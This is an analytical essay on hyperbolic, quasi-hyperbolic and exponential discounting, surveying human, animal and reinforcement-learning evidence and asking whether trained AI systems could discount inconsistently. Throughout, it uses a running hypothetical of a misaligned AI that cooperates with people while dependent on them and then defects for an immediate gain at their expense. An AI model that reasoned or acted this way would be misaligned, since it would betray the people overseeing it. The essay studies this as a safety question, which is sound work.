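# Time-inconsistent discounting in trained AI systems and sudden defection

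## Discounting, preference reversals and the question about AI

Discounting a reward means giving it less weight the longer the wait for it. Economists use discounting to model saving and borrowing, psychologists use it to model impulsiveness in people and animals, and computer scientists use it to set how much later rewards count when they train a learning system. An agent is a person, animal or machine that chooses between courses of action. Its discount function is the weight it gives to a reward at each length of delay. By convention, an immediate reward has a weight of 1.

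An agent's patience depends on how fast the weight falls, while the shape of the decline determines whether the agent keeps to its own plans. With some shapes, an agent choosing between a small reward and a larger, later one prefers to wait for the larger one while both are distant, but takes the smaller one when it is close. Economists call the two options smaller-sooner and larger-later, and the switch a preference reversal if nothing has changed except that the same two rewards are nearer. An agent is time-consistent if, when the moment comes, it still wants to do what it earlier planned for that moment.

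A misaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, may still depend on people for hardware, electricity and permission to keep running. That would give it reasons to cooperate, but most of the benefits would come later. If it discounts inconsistently, it might cooperate for months and then defect, taking an immediate gain at people's expense once one becomes available. Researchers disagree about whether training could produce such a system.

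### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting applies a constant rate. A reward of size A that arrives after t days is worth A × δ^t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.97, each further day of delay removes 3% of the remaining value. The economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed this form in 1937, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary. According to *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019), economists adopted it because it was easy to work with, and neither rationality nor observed behaviour requires it. Money is a partial exception, because an agent that can freely borrow and lend at a daily interest rate i can always swap a later sum for a present one at that rate. Such an agent will discount money exponentially, with δ equal to 1/(1 + i).

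Hyperbolic discounting uses a discount rate that falls as the delay grows. The usual formula values a reward of size A after a delay t at A/(1 + kt), where k sets how steep the discounting is. With k at 0.1 per day, a reward loses about 9% of its value over the first day of waiting, but only 2.4% of its remaining value over the thirty-first.

The beta-delta model, also called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, adds one penalty to the exponential rule. An immediate reward keeps its full value A, and any later reward is worth β × δ^t × A. A β below 1 expresses present bias, and a β of 1 gives exponential discounting. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) points out that the hyperbolic rate declines gradually, whereas the beta-delta model has a single step between the present and everything after it. The model does not specify how long "the present" lasts. It might be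 an hour or a day for a person, and the right unit for a machine is even less obvious.

### An AI that plans to cooperate and then defects

Suppose an AI system will have one chance, on a known day, to gain 40 by defecting. If it keeps cooperating instead, it will gain 100 twenty days later. It discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.1 per day.

Thirty days before the chance to defect, the 40 is worth 40/(1 + 3), or 10. The 100 is fifty days away and is worth 100/(1 + 5), or 16.7, so the system plans to cooperate. On the day itself, the 40 is worth 40, while the 100 is still twenty days away and is worth 100/(1 + 2), or 33.3, so the system defects. With D days to go, the two values are equal when 40/(1 + 0.1D) = 100/(3 + 0.1D), which gives D = 3.3. The system therefore prefers cooperation until about three days before the chance, and then prefers defection.

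The table sets this system beside an exponential one that loses 3% of value a day.

| Days before the chance | Hyperbolic: value of 40 | Hyperbolic: value of 100 | Exponential: value of 40 | Exponential: value of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 | 40.1 |
| 5 | 26.7 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| 0 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 54.4 |

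In the hyperbolic columns, the smaller reward quadruples in value over the month while the larger one only doubles, because a day of delay reduces a reward's value by a larger proportion when the reward is near. In the exponential columns, the larger reward is worth 1.36 times the smaller one in every row. The ratio of the two values is (100 × δ^(D+20)) / (40 × δ^D), which simplifies to 2.5 × δ^20 and so does not depend on D. An exponential system that discounts by more than about 4.5% a day would rank the 40 first, also at every distance. Among rules that depend on delay alone, only exponential discounting guarantees that the ranking stays the same at every distance. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) refers readers to a 1955 proof of this result by the economist Robert Strotz.

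Hyperbolic discounting does not make defection inevitable. If the reward for cooperating were 130 instead of 100, it would still be worth 43.3 on the day the system could defect, which is more than the 40 from defecting, so the system would cooperate. With these delays and this steepness, reversals occur only when the later reward is between 40 and 120.

A beta-delta system could switch with less warning. Suppose δ is 0.99 per day and β is 0.45, a severe present bias. The day before the chance to defect, the 40 is worth 17.8 and the 100 is worth 36.4, so the system prefers cooperation by about two to one. The next day, β no longer applies to the 40, which counts in full, while the 100 is worth 36.8, so the system defects. Someone who could read the systems' valuations would see the hyperbolic system's margin shrink for weeks beforehand, but would see no warning in the beta-delta system until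 the day it defected.

### Reversals in animals and people

Much of the early evidence came from animals. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. One key gave two seconds of access to food after a delay, and the other gave four seconds of access after the same delay plus four seconds. When the shared delay was a hundredth of a second, all six birds took the smaller reward. As the experimenters lengthened the shared delay, all six switched to the larger reward, each before the delay reached eight seconds. When the experimenters shortened it again, four birds went back to the smaller reward, but two kept choosing the larger one on every trial. The experiment took eleven months and 320 sessions, so those two may have kept waiting out of habit, though the data are not enough to tell.

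People behave much like the pigeons in this kind of test. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, found that 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both grew shorter. Green, Fristoe and Myerson (1994), which Read and colleagues cite as related work, used hypothetical sums such as $20 against $50. People who had chosen the smaller, earlier sum switched to the larger one when the experimenters added an equal delay to both. In another study that Read and colleagues describe, the two rewards were four weeks apart. When the smaller one was available immediately, 82% of people chose it, compared with 37% when it was 26 weeks away.

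### A curve measured once and a change of mind

These experiments measured the shape of a discount curve by comparing choices between near rewards with choices between distant ones. None of them followed a single pair of rewards as it approached. Read and colleagues use an example to explain why a future change of mind can't be inferred from the curve's shape. A teenage boy wants to buy his girlfriend a present for her birthday in three weeks. He prefers $100 now to $110 in four weeks, because the $110 would come too late. He also prefers $110 in thirty weeks to $100 in twenty-six. His answers look just like those of a hyperbolic discounter, but he chose the earlier $100 because of the birthday, so when week 26 arrives he will have no reason to abandon the $110.

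Doubt about payment can have the same effect. Someone who suspects that a post-dated cheque will bounce may prefer cash today to a slightly larger post-dated cheque, but still prefer the larger of two cheques when both are post-dated. If the earlier cheque turns out to be good, the later one probably is too, so the person can keep to the plan of waiting for the larger one.

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separates three properties that are often conflated in everyday talk about discounting. Preferences are stationary if, on any given day, the choice between two payments depends only on their sizes and the time between them, not on how far off they are. They are time-invariant if the agent applies the same rule on every date, counting delays from the date of choice. They are time-consistent if the agent ranks two payments with fixed dates the same way whenever it chooses. Any two of these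 properties imply the third. A test held on a single day can check only stationarity, so it can reveal time inconsistency only if we assume that the agent's rule stays the same from one date to the next. The example of the 40 and the 100 also makes this assumption, since k is 0.1 throughout.

Halevy tested the assumption on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student chose between $100 immediately and a series of amounts, from $99 to $110, a week later. Each also chose between $100 in four weeks and the same amounts in five. Four weeks later, the students made the second set of choices again, with the $100 now available immediately. Halevy recorded the later amount at which each student switched from the $100 to the later payment. This amount is close to the student's indifference point, the later amount worth exactly as much to the student as the earlier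 $100.

About 48% of the 117 students were time-consistent, switching at the same amount in week four as they had a month before. The share rises to about 60% if differences of one dollar are ignored. On the first day, 15 students had curves that were not flat, meaning they treated near and distant pairs differently, but they kept to their choices. Another 25 had flat curves on the first day but later changed their choices. Only three students fitted the textbook account exactly, with a present-biased curve on the first day, the same curve a month later and a reversal in between. Of the 61 who were inconsistent in any way, 37 moved towards the immediate payment, which is not reliably more than half. Shortage of cash may explain some of those shifts, because 18 of the 37 had refused every later payment on at least one of the lists with immediate money.

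Other experiments that followed people over time had mixed results. Read and colleagues describe one in which 23 patients in a substance-abuse programme could have a sum on Friday or 25% more on the following Monday. The most common inconsistency was planning to wait for Monday's money but then taking Friday's. In a nearly identical experiment with business students, most shifts were towards waiting. Read and colleagues ran two experiments of their own by email, so that participants could not influence one another, and found that shifts in the two directions were equally common.

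Money may be a poor test, though, because people can borrow and save, so they need not spend a payment on the day they receive it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) therefore used unpleasant work in *Working Over Time*, a working paper later published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2015). Over seven weeks, participants transcribed blurry Greek letters and completed rows of Tetris. They divided the tasks between two workdays a week apart, choosing once a week before the first workday and again on that day. The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to the first workday when they chose in advance, and 24.12, or 9.3% fewer, when they chose on the day. The corresponding estimate of β was 0.888. For cash payments to the same people it was 0.974, and for three-week delays alone the researchers could not distinguish it from 1.

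Halevy fairly objected that the setting had changed between the two decisions, since participants made the first in a laboratory and the second online. But Cerrone et al. (2026) ran their whole experiment online over three days and again found present bias for effort and little or none for money. The effect may also depend on how likely each choice is to take effect. In most of these studies, only a randomly selected choice does. Reddinger (2025) compared choices made two days before a workday with choices made when work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when the consequence was certain.

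The human evidence thus supports real but modest reversals, at least for effort. A β of 0.888 would not be enough to make the AI in the example defect. With no other discounting, an AI with that β would give up a later gain of 100 only for an immediate gain above about 89.

Even when researchers observe a change of mind directly, the cause may be something the person learned between the plan and the act, rather than inconsistent discounting. In one study, many women who had opposed anaesthesia during childbirth asked for it once labour became painful, and writers on discounting have often cited this as a hyperbolic reversal. Read and colleagues note that the switch occurred almost entirely among first-time mothers, who could easily have underestimated the pain. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) shows that, for a broad class of preferences,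 if an agent may have received information between two choices, the choices rule out time consistency only when the later ranking of some pair of options is *always* the reverse of the earlier one, a pattern that data rarely show. The paper also shows that researchers can identify inconsistency when they can put a price on each option.

### Whether the agent sees its own reversals coming

An agent whose preferences will reverse is naive if it does not foresee the reversal, and sophisticated if it does and plans around it. Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate the difference with someone who wants to play video games today and clean a room tomorrow. The naive person sincerely expects to clean tomorrow, but the next day puts it off again with the same expectation. The sophisticated person foresees this delay, and might clean half the room now or promise a roommate $1,000 if the job is not done.

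Researchers can use commitments of this kind to tell present bias from noise. Augenblick and colleagues let participants choose whether their advance plan or their later revision would probably count, and 59% favoured the advance plan when neither option cost anything. Those people had earlier cut 3.58 tasks from the first workday when it arrived, compared with 0.89 for everyone else. Hardly any of them would pay even 25 cents for the commitment, so their wish to be bound was weak. Cerrone et al. asked people to predict their own later choices and found them partly sophisticated. They expected to choose about three more tasks for future workdays than for the present one, and they actually chose about four more.

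The AI in the example could be naive or sophisticated. Thirty days ahead, a naive system would honestly report that it intends to cooperate, but the report would be a poor predictor of its behavior. A sophisticated system would expect to defect and, because it still prefers the 100 at that stage, would have a motive to prevent the defection.

### Four answers to the question about AI

One view is that training will produce inconsistent discounting. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if the preferences of an artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people across most kinds of mental work) emerge from its code in ways nobody planned, they "will almost certainly be time-inconsistent". Most possible discount functions are inconsistent, and there is no particular reason for an unplanned process to produce an exponential one. A system that adopted human preferences might also acquire human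 inconsistency.

On the opposing view, capable systems are likely to be time-consistent. A system that can foresee its preference reversals can also foresee that they will keep it from getting what it now wants, so it has a motive to remove them or commit in advance not to act on them. Miller and Yampolskiy themselves describe how a system could rewrite its preferences for that purpose, though they also give reasons why it might put this off.

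On another view, the argument about discount functions is largely irrelevant, because sudden defection doesn't require time-inconsistency. A system that discounts exponentially at 5% a day values the 100 at 35.8 on the day it has the chance to defect, so it prefers the 40 then and at every earlier date. It gains nothing by defecting earlier, so it cooperates until that day and then defects as planned. From outside, it behaves the same as the hyperbolic system, but its preference never reversed. Patience could also vary at random. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models borrowers whose discount factor takes a new value in each period. These borrowers are time-consistent, because they plan for every value that might come up and follow the plan, but if they overestimate how patient they will be, they can behave like naive present-biased borrowers.

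The remaining answer is that current AI models have no stable time preference. On this view, a language model (a system trained to predict and produce text) makes choices that shift so much with the wording of the question that no single discount function describes them. A curve fitted to its answers would then be little help in predicting what the model will do when an immediate gain appears.

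## Which discount functions let an agent keep to its plans

An agent can weight a future reward by its date or by its distance from the present. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If he looked forward to it because that day was his birthday, the weight he gave it would stay the same as the day approached, but if all that mattered was how soon he would drink it, the weight would rise.

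Strotz then imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods and plans how much to consume at each moment. When the person reconsiders later, every remaining date is nearer and has a new weight. The old plan is still best only if the new weights are in the same proportions as the old ones. If a date's weight depends only on how far away it is, the weights must therefore fall at a constant percentage rate as dates get further away. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

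### Weights that keep their proportions

Strotz assumed that an agent applies one function of delay throughout its life. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, dropped that assumption and let the agent have a new list of weights at every step. Write w(s, t) for the weight that the agent gives, on date s, to a reward on date t. The agent is time-consistent if its best plans are the same from every date, in every environment it could face. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this holds exactly when, for each date s, there is a positive number α_s such that

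w(s, t) = α_s × w(1, t) for every date t from s onwards.

For an agent to keep to its plans, the weights at each later date must be a rescaling of the original weights. Rescaling multiplies the value of every plan by the same number, so it does not change the ranking of plans.

No other discount function works, because if the proportion between the weights of two dates changes, some choice between two rewards will make the agent change its mind. For example, the hyperbolic system from earlier, with k at 0.1 per day, might have to choose between a reward on day 30 and a reward of 100 on day 50. On day 0 it gives the two dates weights of 1/4 and 1/6, so the 100 is worth as much to it as 66.7 on day 30. When day 30 arrives, the weights are 1 and 1/3, and the 100 is worth only as much as 33.3. If the early reward is between 33.3 and 66.7, the system plans on day 0 to wait for the 100 but prefers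 the early reward on day 30. *General Time Consistent Discounting*, the journal version (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), uses the midpoint of this range in its proof, which here is 50. The 40 in the earlier example is also in the range. If the weights had kept their proportions, the two limits would be equal and no early reward could cause a reversal.

To derive Strotz's result, suppose the weight w(n) depends only on the delay n, with w(0) = 1. Each day that passes shortens every delay by one day, so a reward that had weight w(n + 1) yesterday has weight w(n) today. For the agent to be consistent, w(n) must equal α × w(n + 1), with the same α for every n. Each extra day of delay then multiplies the weight by 1/α, so w(1) = 1/α, w(2) = 1/α² and so on. This is exponential discounting, with δ = 1/α.

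If weights can also depend on the date, many other rules are consistent. An agent can assign any weights to future dates and will keep to its plans as long as it never revises those weights. One example is power discounting, in which a reward at step t of the agent's life has weight 1/t^p, with p greater than 1. If p is 1.01, the weight falls by about 9% between steps 10 and 11 and by about 1% between steps 100 and 101. The agent's discount rate falls over time, much as a hyperbolic discounter's rate falls with delay. But the agent keeps to its plans because the drop between steps 100 and 101 is about 1% whether it considers it at step 10 or at step 100.

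A falling discount rate therefore causes reversals only when the steep part of the curve moves along with the agent. In Halevy's terms, power discounting is time-consistent but neither stationary nor time-invariant. Millner and Heal (2018) point out that some economists have used "time consistency" to mean stationarity and time invariance combined, a definition that would exclude cases like power discounting.

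### A fixed end date and a sliding horizon

For AI systems, the most important case may be a simple cut-off. A system with a fixed end date might give a weight of 1 to everything up to 31 December and 0 to anything later. Each date keeps its weight as the year passes, so the system is time-consistent. A system with a sliding horizon might instead always give a weight of 1 to the next thirty days and 0 to anything beyond them. Every day, another date's weight changes from 0 to 1, and since no rescaling can turn 0 into 1, the system is time-inconsistent.

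A fixed end date and a sliding horizon can look equally short-sighted on any single day, but they differ as time passes. The system discussed earlier can gain 40 by defecting on a known day, or 100 twenty days later by continuing to cooperate. Suppose it has a sliding horizon of 25 days, counting today. From 24 days before the chance to defect until five days before, the horizon includes the 40 but not the 100, so the system plans to defect. Four days before, the horizon reaches the 100 and the system switches to cooperating, which is the reverse of the hyperbolic system's behaviour. With a horizon of 20 days or less, the 100 would still be beyond the horizon on the day itself, and the system would defect. With a fixed end date, the system would have planned from the start to cooperate if the date fell after the 100 was due, or to defect if it fell between the two rewards.

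Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent keeps putting off a reward for a larger, later one and ends up with nothing. At each step, the agent can either collect a reward or wait. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on, and waiting earns no reward. The agent has a sliding horizon of two steps, so it counts the present step and the next one equally and ignores the rest. At step one it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and waits, and at step two it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because the next reward is always larger, the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never does.

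Even an agent with a longer horizon, one that gave full weight to the next thousand steps, would wait forever, because the best reward within its horizon would always be at the last step. By contrast, an agent with a fixed end date at step 10 waits until then and collects 10/11. An exponential agent with δ = 0.9 collects at step 3, because the 3/4 available then is worth more than the discounted reward from waiting one more step, 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72.

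Programs that play games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead, which is a sliding horizon. Lattimore and Hutter observe that these programs seldom go badly wrong in this way, presumably because few games have a prize that keeps growing while the player waits.

### What a small inconsistency costs

Real systems will rarely satisfy the rescaling condition perfectly, if only because computers round numbers. Lattimore and Hutter therefore asked how much an agent can lose if it is nearly consistent. They measured the loss by the agent's original weights, as the value of its best original plan minus the value of what it gets by re-planning at every step. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let Δ_s be the total change in the agent's weights for all later dates between step s and step s + 1. If everything from step t onwards is worth at most ε by the original weights, then

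loss ≤ ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_(t−1).

An exponential agent's weights can be written to depend only on the date, which makes every Δ zero. Rounding errors raise the Δs slightly above zero, so the loss is small. The same reasoning covers an exponential agent that can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. With δ at 0.9 and a horizon of 50 steps, its loss is below 0.06, compared with a maximum possible return of 10. The horizon slides forward, but the steps that enter it carry so little weight that they rarely change the agent's plans.

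The bound is weak for hyperbolic discounting. With the usual formula, the changes in weight from one day to the next add up to 1 however small k is. The loss the bound allows therefore grows by 1 a day, the most a single reward can be worth.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the loss comes close to this bound. Their agent values every later step equally, up to a fixed end date, but gives no weight to the step it is on. It travels along a road with a turning at every step, and each turning leads to steady rewards slightly better than those from the turning before. If the agent delays by one step, it loses only the current reward, which it gives no weight, so it always goes on to the next turning. By the end it has lost almost all the reward its original plan would have earned.

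### Resolute, naive and sophisticated policies

If an agent's ranking of plans changes over time, "do what is best" no longer determines what it should do. Skalse and Abate define three ways it might act. They treat behaviour as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. Here d(n) is the discount function at delay n, and V_n is the value of everything still to come, discounted as though n steps had already passed, with weights d(n), d(n + 1), d(n + 2) and so on.

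- A policy is *resolute* if, after any history of n steps, no other policy has a higher V_n. The agent keeps judging by the weights it had at the start.
- A policy is *naive* if every action it takes is the opening move of some plan that maximises V_0. The agent resets the clock at each step and makes a fresh plan.
- A policy is *sophisticated* if every action maximises V_0 on the assumption that all later actions will come from the same policy. The agent also resets the clock at each step.

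Their example is a gym membership. Joining costs 1, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefit, one step after that, is 30. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so its weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. From home, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which beats staying home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The resolute agent joins and exercises. The naive agent joins, then goes home without exercising. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never joins.

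When the AI in the running example gets its chance to defect, it cooperates only if it follows a resolute policy. A sophisticated system would defect just as a naive one would, unless it had removed that option earlier. Thirty days before the chance arises, it values cooperation 6.7 above defection, so it would give up anything worth less than that to remove the option to defect. Strotz called this precommitment. He thought uncertainty kept people from using it more often, since they also give things up to keep their options open. His alternative, "consistent planning", was to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow.

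Skalse and Abate prove that all three definitions reduce to ordinary optimal behaviour under exponential discounting. Under other discount functions, the definitions differ in what an agent must remember. Suppose an agent can take 2 now or 3 one step later, again with k at 1. If it starts at this choice, the 2 is worth 2 and the 3 is worth 1.5. If it reaches the choice after two steps, a resolute agent still uses its original weights, so the 2 is worth 0.67 and the 3 is worth 0.75. It should therefore take the 2 in the first case and wait in the second, although the options are identical. This means a resolute agent needs to know how much time has passed, while naive and sophisticated agents do not. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) found that learning agents with information about elapsed time outperformed an earlier method that ignored it.

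For a sophisticated agent, Lattimore and Hutter treat each step as a separate player in a game, with its own weights for the rewards. In their example, the first player can take 4 and finish, or take 1 and hand over to the second player. The second player can then take 3 and finish, or take 1 and leave 3 for the third step. The first player weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so it values the immediate 4 at 8 and the patient sequence of 1, 1 and 3 at 9. But the second player weights the last two steps 3 and 1, so it will take the 3 immediately. The first player values the resulting sequence of 1 and 3 at only 5, so it should take the 4.

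Lattimore and Hutter show that, under their assumptions, there is always at least one policy from which no player would want to depart, but there may be several. The agent with the two-step horizon has two: collect at odd-numbered steps, or collect at even-numbered ones. Under either policy the agent collects a reward, because a player who expects the next one to wait will collect now. The first player would choose the even-numbered policy, which yields 2/3 instead of 1/2. At step two, however, the player would prefer to switch to the odd-numbered policy and get 3/4 at step three. If every player could switch policies like this, the agent would again postpone collecting forever. Lattimore and Hutter found surprisingly little work on how the players should settle on one policy, and took that as a further reason to build agents with time-consistent discounting.

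Deciding when to stop cooperating has the same structure as an optimal stopping problem in mathematics. Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, give the example of a smoker whose best plan is always to quit tomorrow. A naive agent stops at the first moment when stopping immediately beats every later stopping time. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last possible date. At each point, it compares stopping immediately with stopping when its later selves would actually stop. Robert Pollak introduced this backward method for Strotz's problem in 1968, and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin later applied it to stopping. The method needs a last date to start from, and Jin and Yang report that there is still no widely accepted definition of the sophisticated solution for agents with no final step or in continuous time.

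### A planning agent that procrastinated

The theorems show that an inconsistent agent will change its plans in some environment, but not how often. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, looked for such changes in a simulated agent that knew its environment perfectly and planned by searching through possible futures. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or move towards a reward of 1,000, which required six such moves in a row. The agent re-planned at every step, and the researchers compared each action with the plan the agent had made one step earlier.

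Lamont and colleagues tried eleven values of k between 1.0 and 3.0. Below 1.8 the agent always worked towards the 1,000, and above 1.8 it always took the 4, in both cases as it had planned. Over 200 steps, the agent that worked towards the 1,000 earned 33,000, and the one that took the 4 earned 792. At exactly 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then start on the six steps to the 1,000. It never started, and all 200 of its actions were inconsistent with its previous plan. The researchers detected no inconsistent actions under exponential or power discounting, although the behaviour of the agent with power discounting changed greatly. It took the 4 for about the first hundred steps, then began to collect the 1,000 from time to time, and finally pursued only the 1,000.

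Inconsistency appeared at only one of the eleven settings, but exact arithmetic predicts procrastination at different values of k. If the agent starts at once, the 1,000 is five steps away and is worth 1,000/(1 + 5k). If it takes the 4 first, the total is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 6k). At k = 1.8, starting at once is worth 100 and taking the 4 first is worth 88.7, so the agent should start at once. Taking the 4 first is worth more only when k is above about 8, and it is then worth more every time the agent reconsiders. A perfect planner would have kept to its plans at all eleven settings, but would procrastinate forever at any setting above 8.

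The result at 1.8 may therefore come from the search, which only estimates the value of each plan, or from the program's code. A similar discrepancy occurs with exponential discounting. With δ at 0.5, the 1,000 is worth about 31 at the start and an endless run of 4s is worth 8, yet the simulated agent wavered between the two.

The simulation is thus poor evidence about how common reversals are, but it illustrates how an agent with an inconsistent discount function can keep to its plans for as long as it is observed. Whether the agent breaks its plans depends on whether it encounters rewards in the range where its ranking of them reverses as time passes.

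## The case that training will produce inconsistent discounting

Miller and Yampolskiy consider three possible sources of an AI system's preferences about time. Programmers could choose the preferences, the system could take them from human brains, or they could emerge from its code in ways nobody predicted. Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to choose a time-consistent rule if they can. They think preferences that emerge unplanned would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most discount functions are.

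### From "most functions" to "most likely"

The claim that most discount functions are time-inconsistent is correct if an agent's weights depend only on delay, because in that case only exponential weights are consistent. A process that set the weight for each delay independently would have practically no chance of producing exponential weights.

The result depends on what one counts, though. If training instead gave the agent a fixed list of weights for calendar dates, the same kind of reasoning would make consistency certain. Miller and Yampolskiy have in mind an AI that measures every delay from the present and applies the same function each day. A system without a reliable sense of the date may well work this way, but counting discount functions can't show that it does.

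A near miss, like a rounding error, may also be harmless. The AI in the running example will plan on the 100 and then take the 40 only if its discount weights make a twenty-day wait remove more than 60% of a reward's value when the wait starts now, and less than 60% when it starts some weeks ahead. A function chosen at random could just as easily have the opposite shape, and the AI would then plan to defect but end up cooperating, as the system with the 25-day sliding horizon did. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to expect defection in particular.

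Training also favors some traits over others. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned the most reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which each possible response had a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a separate trait. The trait became more common during training when it tended to accompany high quality, and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. If none of the responses showed the trait, training could not change how common it was.

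The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how its developers trained a language model, gives a simple rule for the same process. With each batch of training, the tendency towards a behaviour changes by

c × p × A,

where p is how common the behaviour was before reinforcement learning, A is its average advantage in reward, and c is a constant of the training recipe. The developers also derived a version for the reward itself. After fitting the constant on one run, they compared its predictions with the actual gains across 318 runs and found a correlation of 0.79.

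By this rule, the effect of reinforcement learning on inconsistent discounting depends on how common such discounting is at the start and whether it earns reward. If a task rewards finishing more than stopping early, abandoning a plan for a small early gain will usually lower the score, so training on such tasks should make reversals rarer. But a task that lasts an hour doesn't directly reward or penalize how a model weighs today against next month. Over those longer delays, the model may keep whatever tendency it started with. It could also develop a new one as a side effect, for example if training that rewards quick completion makes it hastier in general.

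The argument from unplanned preferences is therefore more plausible when the delay is longer than any training task. It still requires an explanation of how inconsistent discounting would arise, and there are several candidates.

### Impatience copied from human text

Language models first learn by predicting text, nearly all of it by or about people, and could pick up human inconsistency from it. Miller and Yampolskiy raise this possibility but do not measure how much would carry over. A model that copied the average present bias for effort in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues would still wait for the 100.

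Text is also a skewed record of how people behave. People write down intentions, excuses and advice, much of which recommends patience, but they rarely write anything at the moment they skip the gym. A model could thus learn to write like a person who plans to wait without learning what that person does when the time comes. It would also learn from textbooks, which describe reversals as more regular than they were among Halevy's students. The skew toward intentions and advice would make a model look more patient than people are, while the textbooks would make it look less consistent. A human-looking discount curve in a model's answers would not prove that the model reverses its choices, just as the same curve doesn't prove it for a person.

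A model trained on text from millions of writers learns from people who differ widely in patience. Combining their discount rates can produce inconsistent discounting even if each person discounts consistently. Reinforcement learning researchers have deliberately built systems that combine discount rates to produce this effect.

### A hyperbolic agent made of exponential parts

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the value of an action with a shortcut. The value now equals the immediate reward plus δ times the value of whatever comes next, so the system can learn from one step at a time without waiting to see the whole future. The shortcut requires a constant discount rate. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, found a way to keep it and still discount hyperbolically. They used the fact that

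∫₀¹ δ^(kt) dδ = 1/(1 + kt).

With k at 1, the left side is the average of δ^t over every δ from 0 to 1. That average is 1/2 for a reward one step away, 1/3 for two steps and 1/4 for three, which are the hyperbolic weights. A hyperbolic discounter therefore gives a reward the same value as the average across exponential discounters whose δs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The same holds for a series of rewards, because the average of the sums is the sum of the averages.

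Fedus and colleagues could not use infinitely many discount rates, so they chose a limited set. A single neural network estimated the value of each action at every rate in the set. The agent then took the action with the highest weighted sum of estimates.

In any mixture of different exponential rates, the combined discount rate falls with delay because the impatient components lose weight fastest. At a delay of one step, every component has some influence on the average, but at fifty steps only the patient ones still give the reward any noticeable weight. As two rewards approach, a mixture can therefore switch from preferring the larger, later one to preferring the smaller, sooner one, but never the reverse. The counting argument doesn't establish this direction.

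The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong exponential agent, on 14 of 19 randomly selected Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then built a control agent that learned the same set of value estimates but chose its actions using a single exponential rate, and it did about as well. The improvement seems to have come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, with no noticeable gain from acting on the hyperbolic average. Developers therefore have a practical reason to build several discount rates into one system, but this experiment gives them no reason to prefer choosing actions by the hyperbolic average.

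Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, objected that the agent's policy is static, meaning that it ignores elapsed time, which a resolute agent needs to know. Moghimi and colleagues add that the agent pursues an objective that resets at every step, so its behaviour need not be the best by any fixed standard. The method fails as a way to carry out a hyperbolic plan. But an agent that restarts its clock at every step is close to the naive agent that Skalse and Abate define, and researchers built this one while trying to make agents cope better with risk.

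Moghimi and colleagues propose repairing the inconsistency by changing the mixture over time. After t steps, they multiply each component's original weight by δ^t, using that component's δ, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Patient components then gain influence at exactly the rate needed to keep the agent following its original plan. Over 50 Atari games, with three runs of each, the repaired agent outperformed the inconsistent one on 39. The mean improvement was about 40% and the median about 18%. The repaired agent also considerably outperformed a version of the inconsistent agent that received the time as an input, so information about time does not explain the whole gain.

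These results count against this route for delays within a training task. If restarting the clock lowers a system's score, training for high scores will tend to remove that behaviour.

### Characters with different patience

A mixture can also arise without designed value estimates. A language model learns to write as many kinds of people, and its decisions might combine characters who differ in patience. Suppose a patient character with a δ of 0.97 per day and an impatient one with a δ of 0.90 have equal weight. In the running example, the patient character always prefers the 100 and the impatient one always prefers the 40.

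A mixture that averages their valuations does change its preference. Thirty days before the chance to defect, it values the 40 at 8.9 and the 100 at 11.2, so it favours cooperation. On the day itself, it values the 40 at 40 and the 100 at 33.3, so it defects. Its preference switches about nine days before the chance. When both rewards are far off, the impatient character places little value on either, so the patient character's preference decides the outcome. As the 40 gets close, the impatient character values it almost in full, and its preference for the 40 outweighs the patient character's preference for the 100.

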